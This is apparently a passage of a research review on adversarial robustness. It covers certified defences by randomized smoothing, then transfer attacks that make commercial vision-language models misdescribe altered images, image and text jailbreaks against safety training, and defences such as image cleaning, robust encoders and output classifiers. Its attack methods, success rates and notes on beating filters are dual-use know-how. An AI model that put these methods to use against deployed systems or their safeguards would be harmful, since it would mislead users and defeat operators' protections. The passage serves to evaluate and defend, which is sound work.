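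Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. Diffusion models normally work in many steps, which produces sharper pictures, but the extra detail is often invented and can suggest the wrong class. In their later tests, a more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise at each step did better than a single step. With heavy noise (σ = 1), it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but required 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

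Certification was already slow with a single run. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image, so the 10,000 copies behind one certificate would take about four hours on one graphics card.

The approach also works without the original training data. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses only a few synthetic images to adapt a denoiser to CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. It reports better provable robustness than earlier methods that had the full training data.

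### Certified accuracy since 2019

PixelDP, by Lecuyer and colleagues, was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, though its proof gave smaller radii. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, uses adversarial examples to train the classifier that it smooths. DRT, by Yang, Li and colleagues, and Boosting, by Horváth and colleagues, smooth an ensemble. The table gives certified accuracies that Carlini and colleagues collected for several ℓ2 radii. Each entry uses the noise level that gave the best result.

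| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2019) | 2.0% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 27.0% |
| DRT (2021) | 60.2% | 39.8% | 46.8% | 30.4% |
| Boosting (2022) | 60.4% | 38.8% | 57.0% | 28.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 29.5% |
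| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned (2022) | 65.5% | 35.5% | – | – |

The progress at a radius of 0.5 is large, and a stronger attack can't undo it, unlike many of the gains in earlier sections. The diffusion denoiser raised the record on ImageNet by 14 points and also improved clean accuracy to 82.8%. The classifiers in the last two rows were trained on extra images, but this explains little of the gain on CIFAR-10, since a fine-tuned classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% at 0.5.

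Certified accuracy has improved much less at larger radii. At a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, the best entry is only about 3 percentage points above SmoothAdv. At 3.0, the diffusion denoiser's accuracy fell to 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for DRT. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very heavy.

Some recent figures look much higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, and 76.1% at 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an input, so it is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, and an ℓ1 guarantee covers fewer perturbations than an ℓ2 guarantee with the same radius. Unlike ordinary smoothing, the method saves computation by treating the network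 as linear near each input. This is only approximately true, so the figures are only as reliable as the approximation.

### Asymmetric noise

Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise everywhere, though the corner of a photograph usually matters less than the object in the middle. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each pixel value its own noise level. Their method, UCAN, can also add a fixed offset to each value. If σᵢ multiplies the noise on value *i*, and *R* is the radius that ordinary smoothing would give for the same votes, the guarantee covers every change δ for which

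$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2} \le R$$

This region is a stretched ball. With two values and multipliers of 0.5 and 2, it extends to 0.5*R* in one direction and 2*R* in the other. An attacker can push in the weaker direction, so the guaranteed radius is 0.5*R*. Hong and colleagues also report a volume-based measure, which equals *R* here, but they acknowledge that it isn't a formal guarantee.

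On CIFAR-10, their best certified accuracy is 81% at radius 0.5, 77% at 1.0 and 65% at 2.25, where the best earlier method in their comparison reached 23%. On ImageNet they report 62% at 0.5, below the diffusion denoiser's 71.1%, but still 50% at 2.0.

An operator couldn't use the guarantee behind these figures. They come from the version of UCAN in which a small network computes the noise levels and offsets for each image. The proof assumes that these values are computed from the clean image and stay fixed while the attacker changes it. A deployed system receives only the altered image, so it would compute different values and run a smoothed classifier that the proof doesn't cover.

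In an extreme case, the noise-choosing network could classify a photograph as a dog and add an offset that the main classifier always labels "dog". With the offset fixed, hardly any change to the photograph would alter the vote, and the calculated radius would be huge. But an attacker could alter the photograph so that the first network classified it as a cat and added the "cat" offset instead. Hong and colleagues observed that their network produces large offsets to compensate for heavy noise, so a milder form of this effect may explain part of the gain.

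UCAN discusses the problem in earlier methods whose noise depends on the input, and notes that those methods gave up performance to keep a valid guarantee. UCAN instead applies the certificate to the clean input and keeps the noise the same for every perturbation of it. This makes the theorem correct, but it assumes that the system knows the clean input. UCAN also has versions that avoid the problem by using one noise pattern for all images, either set by hand or learned from the dataset. The learned pattern improved certified accuracy by radius only modestly, and the hand-set patterns reduced it on CIFAR-10.

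### Ensembles of smoothed networks

The smoothing theorem also applies when *f* is an ensemble. Every member scores each noisy copy, the system combines their scores into one label, and the vote over the noisy copies gives the radius. The certificate covers attacks on all the members at once, the kind of attack that defeated several of the uncertified ensembles.

Averaging can also enlarge the radius. Suppose that, as the noise varies, the gap between the correct class's score and its closest rival's follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and that any two members' gaps have a correlation of ρ. For *K* members,

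$$R = \frac{\sigma\, m}{s\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}$$

With σ = 0.5 and *m* = *s*, one network has a radius of 0.50. Five networks with a correlation of 0.5 have a radius of 0.65, because averaging cancels some of the variation and raises the correct label's share of the votes from 84% to 90%. At that correlation, adding more networks cannot raise the radius above 0.71. If all the networks respond to noise in the same way, the correlation is 1 and averaging does not increase the radius.

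Boosting relies on this reduction in variance, while DRT trains the members to differ. The published gains over well-trained single networks are small. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 60.4% for Boosting, 60.2% for DRT and 59.0% for MACER, a 2020 method that trains a single network to have large certified radii. The ensembles have a clearer advantage on ImageNet at large radii. At a radius of 3.0, DRT reached 23.4% and SmoothAdv 20.0%. Ensembles also need more computation than a single network, because each member has to process all the noisy copies.

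*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with features meant to stop adversarial examples from transferring between the models in an ensemble. It trains one teacher network, then five student networks on noisy images labelled with the teacher's probabilities. The amount of noise and the degree to which the probabilities are smoothed differ between students. In use, the system adds noise to the input again and combines the students' outputs. It either gives more weight to students with higher certified accuracy or takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the outputs.

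To test transfer, they attacked one member at a time and recorded how often the attack succeeded across the ensemble. They compared CEAR with SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks, and with a single smoothed network. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| System | Where the attacks came from | ℓ2 budget 0.35 | ℓ∞ budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single smoothed network | The same network | 33.18% | 96.56% |
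| SWEEN | One member at a time | 45.29% | 60.10% |
| CEAR, weighted vote | One member at a time | 16.79% | 46.00% |

Sadig and colleagues present the fall from 96.56% to 46% as evidence that CEAR resists transfer, but the single network faced attacks made with its own gradients. Such direct attacks should succeed more often than transferred ones whatever the defence. The relevant comparison is with SWEEN, over which CEAR has a 14-point advantage under the ℓ∞ budget. The test doesn't include an attack on all five members together or one from a surrogate outside the ensemble.

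CEAR also relies partly on obscured gradients, which Sadig and colleagues say is the purpose of its added noise. They acknowledge that such defences have given a false sense of security, and include the certificate for that reason. But they tested CEAR with only three gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack, leaving out its query-based attack, which needs no gradients. An ℓ∞ change of 0.03 can also have an ℓ2 length of 1.66, and even at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, no version of CEAR certified more than 15% of CIFAR-10 images. For most images, then, only the experiment supports the 46% figure.

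CEAR's certified results improve on the baselines in the paper. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best version of CEAR reached 51% certified accuracy, against 46% for SWEEN and 37% for the single network. However, reported results for DRT and Boosting were already about 60% at that radius, and Sadig and colleagues did not compare CEAR with either.

### Certificates for text

None of these proofs carries over directly to text, because a word, unlike a pixel value, can't change by a small numerical amount. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and a developer could certify a radius around those numbers, but an attacker who replaces one word can move them much further than that radius.

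A guarantee for text has to specify how many edits it covers. Suppose an attacker tries to get a harmful request past a filter by adding up to 20 words to the end. The operator can run the filter on the whole message and on 20 shorter versions, each with one more word removed from the end, and block the message if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter would have flagged that request, the operator will block the message whatever words the attacker added and whichever model the attacker used to find them.

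The guarantee requires running the filter 21 times, which produces more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the different versions were independent, the operator would block 19% of harmless messages. If the attacker can insert words anywhere, the number of versions grows very quickly. Removing up to three words from a 100-word message in every possible way gives 166,751 versions. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

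Smoothing can certify a language model's answers when the inputs are numbers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to numerical features of network traffic before classification, and its certificates do not cover changes to words. In its tests, robustness to transfer attacks exceeded certified accuracy every time, by up to 30 points.

### Changes outside the radius

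Critics of certification argue that real attackers have no reason to stay within a norm bound. The creators of the phishing pages mentioned earlier cropped, masked and blurred their images, which can change them by far more than any certified radius. Harmless changes can also exceed a certified radius. Raising every pixel value in an ImageNet photograph by one step out of 255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.52. Most classifiers should cope with such a slight change, but the diffusion denoiser's certified accuracy was only 38% at a radius of 1.5, so there is no proof that it would classify most images correctly after this change.

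*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) replies that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, because a system can hardly be trusted with larger changes if an invisible one can alter its answer. It also argues that certification ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it, and that accuracy, robustness and provability may be compatible in principle.

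The argument about a minimum requirement is convincing, and it makes certified accuracy a useful measure even for an operator who also faces cropped and blurred images. But certification doesn't make a system secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more protection than a certificate provides, and that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification methods. Certification also ends the cycle of attack and defence only for perturbations within the certified radius. At 16/255, far outside that radius, the smoothed model still misclassified most images under the strongest transfer attacks in the shared benchmark.

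## Tests on language and vision-language models in use

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Usually, an image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a small connector passes them to a language model, which processes them along with the user's text. Many open systems use CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, as their encoder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the encoders in their commercial models, so outsiders have to prepare gradient-based attacks against them on other models.

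In their survey, Gu and colleagues described transfer between large multimodal models as "still very limited", although researchers had already transferred altered images from CLIP to open systems such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and from open encoders to Google's Bard. That judgement is now out of date for images that make a model describe something that isn't there, but it has held up better for images meant to defeat a model's safety training.

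### How an altered image changes a description

The attacker starts with a source image, such as a photograph of a pizza, and a target image, such as a photograph of elephants. They look for a small change to the pizza that makes several surrogate encoders represent it as they represent the elephants. For surrogate encoders *f*₁ to *f_M*, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} D\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{target})\big)$$

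where *D* measures how far apart two embeddings are. If the victim's encoder makes the same mistake, its language model receives an embedding of elephants and describes elephants. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of this, including the pizza, from the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude.

Early attacks compared whole images and mostly failed on commercial models. M-Attack, introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), compares random crops at each of 300 steps, using three versions of CLIP as surrogates. Every crop has to resemble the target, so the perturbation needs to include details of the target, not just a general likeness. The table gives success rates on 100 images.

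| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

These tests have no fixed list of labels, so they need a judge. The victim model writes a caption for the altered image and another for the target image, and GPT-4o scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. A stricter measure used keywords that people had chosen for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". By this measure, the attack usually conveyed the target's main subject but seldom the whole scene. At the largest budget, GPT-4o's captions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

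An attack's reported success rate can depend more on how success is measured than on which attack is used. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) also tested M-Attack on Claude 3.5 but reports a targeted success rate of 7%, compared with 29% in the original test.

### Success rates on commercial models

Two larger studies in 2026 used 1,000 pairs of images, a budget of 16/255 and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from seven companies in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, prepared on three versions of CLIP, succeeded on 44.5% of pairs with GPT-5.4, 50.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.6. Among open models, the rate ranged from 28.0% for Gemma 3 27B to 87.1% for GLM-4.6V.

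The Gemma figure is probably too high. Four older attacks that succeeded at most 2% of the time on every other model scored 9% to 16% on Gemma, so the judge seems to have rated its captions as similar even when the attack had little effect. The near-zero scores on the other models are reassuring because they mean unrelated captions rarely pass the threshold.

Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference. With reasoning switched on, the attack succeeded 46.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, 51.0% against Gemini 3 Flash and 74.0% against Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning starts. If so, the model reasons from a false but convincing embedding, with no obvious sign of the error.

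Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches the target's overall embedding and pairs groups of image patches with similar groups in the target. At each step it averages gradients over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance, much as OPS does with transformed copies when it attacks classifiers. They added two surrogates to the three versions of CLIP: DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model.

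In August 2026 they repeated the test on newer models with the same 1,000 pairs. M-Attack-V2 is a later version of M-Attack.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error on each figure is about 3 points either way. The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to fool than the older ones, and the small rise for Gemini may be due to chance. IAU-FOA still succeeded more than half the time on every commercial model in the study.

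The two 2026 studies report very similar results for older attacks. For M-Attack-V2, Yuan and colleagues measured success rates of 37.9% on GPT-5.4 and 62.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Jia and colleagues measured 38.3% and 63.0%. Few results on transfer attacks have been reproduced so closely. The agreement is useful because the people who designed these attacks also measured their success, which is usually a reason for caution. However, both groups used the same image collections and the same kind of judge, so the agreement doesn't show that the attacks work equally well on other kinds of images.

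### Differences between model generations

M-Attack has been tested on several generations of commercial models, and the trends differ between companies. Its success rate was 29% on Claude 3.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7 under a looser threshold for success, and 42% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54% on Claude Opus 4.8 under a stricter one. A stricter threshold should lower the success rate, so Claude models have probably become easier to fool with this attack.

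Attack success rates against GPT models have moved the other way, from 95% for GPT-4o to between 22% and 23% for GPT-5.4. The change of threshold explains some of that fall, but probably not all. *DarkLLM* (2026) tested one version of M-Attack on both generations and reports 65% for GPT-4o and 34% for GPT-5-mini, though GPT-5-mini's smaller size could also matter. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compared models of similar size, using attacks that altered both an image and its caption, and found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

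Nobody outside the companies knows what caused these changes. A developer might have trained against such attacks, replaced the encoder for unrelated reasons, or changed how the system resizes images. Any of these could make the target model less similar to the attacker's surrogate models without making it more robust to an attacker with better surrogates.

### Images made to defeat safety training

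To get harmful help that a model would normally refuse, an attacker needs to change how the model behaves as well as what it perceives. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to make images that would do this across models. They tested more than 40 open models and no commercial ones, and used Claude 3 Opus to judge how harmful and how useful the answers were.

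The adversarial images always worked on the models they were made for, even with requests not used to make them, but they almost never worked on other models. Transfer didn't improve when the target model shared an image encoder or a language model with the model the image was made for. An image made to attack eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

Attacks transferred only between closely related models. When two models started from identical weights and one had extra training data, an image made on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The same image scored about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. An image made after one pass through the data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% the model scored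 without any attack.

With eight models closely related to the victim as surrogates, the attack worked nearly as well as a direct one. However, no image transferred to one victim, whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, even though it had the same starting weights and components as the others. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on how the image enters the language model.

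Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure doesn't prove that such attacks are impossible. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) has since reported partial transfer from an open model to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with average success rates of 17%, 30% and 35% at a perturbation budget of 32/255. That is twice the budget of the captioning tests, and all three target models are now old.

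### Why one kind of attack transfers better

The attacker's goal is a better explanation for the difference than the size of the perturbation, which can't explain it because Schaeffer and colleagues let the attacker set every pixel freely. An attacker can change a description just by making the encoder produce the embedding of a different ordinary picture, which the language model then handles normally. Defeating safety training requires an image that makes the language model itself behave in ways it was trained to avoid, and that depends on the connector and the language model as well as the encoder.

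Even among attacks on perception, making a model report specific false content is harder than stopping it from recognising what is there. In the tests from *SGHA-Attack*, the attack stopped Claude 3.5 from recognising the original content in 67% of images but made it report the attacker's chosen content in only 26%.

This also helps to explain why a shared encoder matters in one case and not the other. Encoders trained on similar pictures must represent elephants in some consistent way, so if three of them encode an image as elephants, a fourth probably will too. Yuan and colleagues' attack, made using only CLIP, also worked on open models with encoders from two other families. But two language models need not respond alike to an embedding that no ordinary picture would produce. Gupta and colleagues apply their distinction between inputs and representations here, treating an image as closer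 to a change in the language model's internal state than to an ordinary input.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another cause, that images give the attacker too much freedom. There are about 10^2,000,000 possible 512-by-512 images, but at most about 10^100 possible short strings in a well-known text attack. With so many images to choose from, an attacker can find one that fits any eight models and no others. This would explain why attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because captioning attacks transfer despite a similar freedom. An attacker who can change each pixel value of a 224-by-224 image by at most 16/255 still has more than 10^200,000 options. The attacker's goal must narrow the search, presumably because few small changes can imitate a real photograph for several encoders at once.

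The choice of surrogates matters for both goals. When Yuan and colleagues used one version of CLIP instead of three, their success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found that attacks without an ensemble were less effective on commercial models, and attributes this to the wider gap between surrogate and victim. Using more than three surrogates may add little, since Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with five and got almost the same results as Yuan and colleagues did with three. For safety training, similarity matters more than number, since eight closely related surrogates had nearly the full effect while eight unrelated ones had none.

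### Transfer of text attacks

Text attacks on safety training have transferred more readily than image attacks. GCG, published in 2023, uses open models to find strings of text that weaken a model's refusals. According to Gupta and colleagues, strings found on an open model raised a combined score for harmful and helpful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Those models are several generations old. Meade and colleagues later questioned how widely such strings transfer in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, which Schaeffer and colleagues cite.

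Gupta and colleagues then tested adversarial text on the kind of open vision-language models that had resisted Schaeffer and colleagues' adversarial images. They took 16 models, created strings using two at a time, and tested the strings on the other 14 without any image. Some strings worked as well on the new models as on the original pair, with success rates of up to 100%. But the same string could succeed 100% of the time on one model and 0% on another. Transfer seemed strongest between models built on the same language model, and sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

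A developer can't treat an average transfer rate as an estimate of the risk to its own model, because a vision-language model that uses the same language model as a popular open system may be much more exposed than one that doesn't.

### Cleaning the image first

Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning an image before sending it to a commercial model. Four are simple operations: JPEG compression, reducing the number of colours, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and smoothing by total-variation minimisation, which removes small fluctuations. The other two, ComDefend and DISCO, use trained networks. The table gives success rates averaged over six commercial models, with 100 pairs for each. MPCAttack is a rival attack that combines features from several kinds of encoder.

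| Cleaning | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colours | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

The best cleaner, DISCO, cut M-Attack-V2's success rate by more than half but IAU-FOA's by less than a third. A developer who had tested DISCO only against M-Attack-V2, the older attack, would have overestimated its value. The median filter did about as well as DISCO and takes almost no computation.

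Without cleaning, all three attacks scored about 10 points higher on these 100 pairs than on the full set of 1,000, so these pairs seem unusually easy to attack. The absolute rates are therefore probably too high, but the comparison between cleaners is still fair because every row uses the same pairs.

Jia and colleagues don't report how much the cleaning harms the models' answers about unaltered images, which an operator would need to know. A median filter blurs fine detail, which matters if users upload photographs of documents. Jia and colleagues also didn't adapt the attack to the cleaners, so operators can't tell how well the cleaners would work against an attacker who expected them. Such an attacker could apply a median filter to the image at every step of the attack, as IAU-FOA already does with changes in brightness, and might regain much of the success rate lost to the filter.

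### Retraining the encoder or the language model

Adversarial training can also be applied to the image encoder alone. TeCoA and FARE are methods of this kind. One way to write the training goal, for a new encoder *f* with weights θ and the original encoder *f*₀, is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The new encoder should give an altered image the same embedding that the old encoder gave the unaltered image. If training succeeds, its embeddings of ordinary images also stay close to the old encoder's, so the developer can replace the encoder without retraining the language model.

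A robust encoder is aimed directly at the captioning attacks, which work by changing the image's embedding. The results on classifiers suggest testing such encoders against larger perturbations and against attacks built on robust surrogates. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 26% of the time at 4/255 and 95% at 16/255, so an encoder trained to resist only the smaller change might leave a model exposed to the larger, more successful attacks. All five encoders used to build IAU-FOA had ordinary training, but if a developer published a robust encoder, it would give attackers the kind of matched surrogate that Fenaux and colleagues found effective against defended classifiers. None of the six defences that Jia and colleagues added was a robust encoder, and outsiders can't tell whether any of the commercial models already contains one.

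For language models, a developer can train on adversarial text or on perturbations of the model's internal activations. Finding adversarial text takes a slow search, but with activations the developer can follow a gradient, as with images. But an attacker using text can produce only some of those activations, so part of the training may be wasted on changes that no text could cause, and may reduce the model's ordinary ability.

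Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal representations mostly fail to transfer between models. Developers can still use these attacks in training because they make the perturbations on the model being trained. The value of this training depends on whether the resulting resistance extends to text and images prepared on other models. Gupta and colleagues propose that an image acts on the language model much as an internal perturbation does. If so, this training might help more against images than against text. A fair test would have to include attacks made on other models trained in the same way.

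### Classifiers around a model

An operator can leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers, one to check what users send and another to check what the model answers. An output classifier is well suited to stopping attacks on safety training because it reads the answer and doesn't have to process the altered image. In the tests described earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues counted an attack as successful when Claude 3 Opus rated the answers as harmful, so an operator who ran the same check on every answer could have blocked many of the successful attacks.

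Such a check would not catch a false description. If an altered photograph of a pizza leads a model to write about elephants, the answer contains nothing harmful for a safety classifier to block. An operator who relies on a model to moderate photographs or read medical scans therefore needs protection at or before the encoder.

Classifiers can also have adversarial examples. According to Gu and colleagues, He and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone could copy a commercial text service built on BERT, an early language model, and use the copy to make adversarial examples that transferred well. An attacker could do the same to an input filter, which is also a text classifier.

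Suppose an image defeats a model's safety training 20% of the time and an output classifier misses 5% of harmful answers. If the two failures are independent, 1% of attempts produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. An attacker who could steer the model towards answers the classifier misses would succeed more often, up to 20% of the time. A classifier's average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the protection it adds, and a better test is to attack the model and the classifier together. The operator also has to consider false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests would turn away 5,000 a day on a service that receives a million of them.

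### What outsiders can measure

All the success rates in this section come from researchers without inside access to the commercial systems. Schaeffer and colleagues include several Anthropic employees, but they tested only open models. A developer could run stronger tests, because it has the weights and can switch each protection on and off. To make its results comparable, it would need to report the same details as anyone else: who made the attack, which surrogates they used, what budget they had, and who judged the answers.

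Outside testers can see only a system's inputs and outputs, so they may not know why an attack failed. The encoder may be robust, the service may have compressed the image, a classifier may have blocked the attack, or the surrogates may have been a poor match for the target model. A better surrogate would overcome the last of these problems but perhaps none of the others. Companies can also change a model or the software around it without announcing it, so a success rate measured in August may not hold in October, and nobody can repeat the test on a version that the company has withdrawn.

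Most of these tests also gave the models only simple tasks. Jia and colleagues asked every model to describe the image in no more than 25 words. A user who asked a specific question about the image might get a more accurate answer or be misled more seriously.

A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. When Jia and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on one set of 1,000 image pairs, an older attack called COA succeeded on 0.1% of them, M-Attack on 21.9%, M-Attack-V2 on 38.3% and IAU-FOA on 67.2%.
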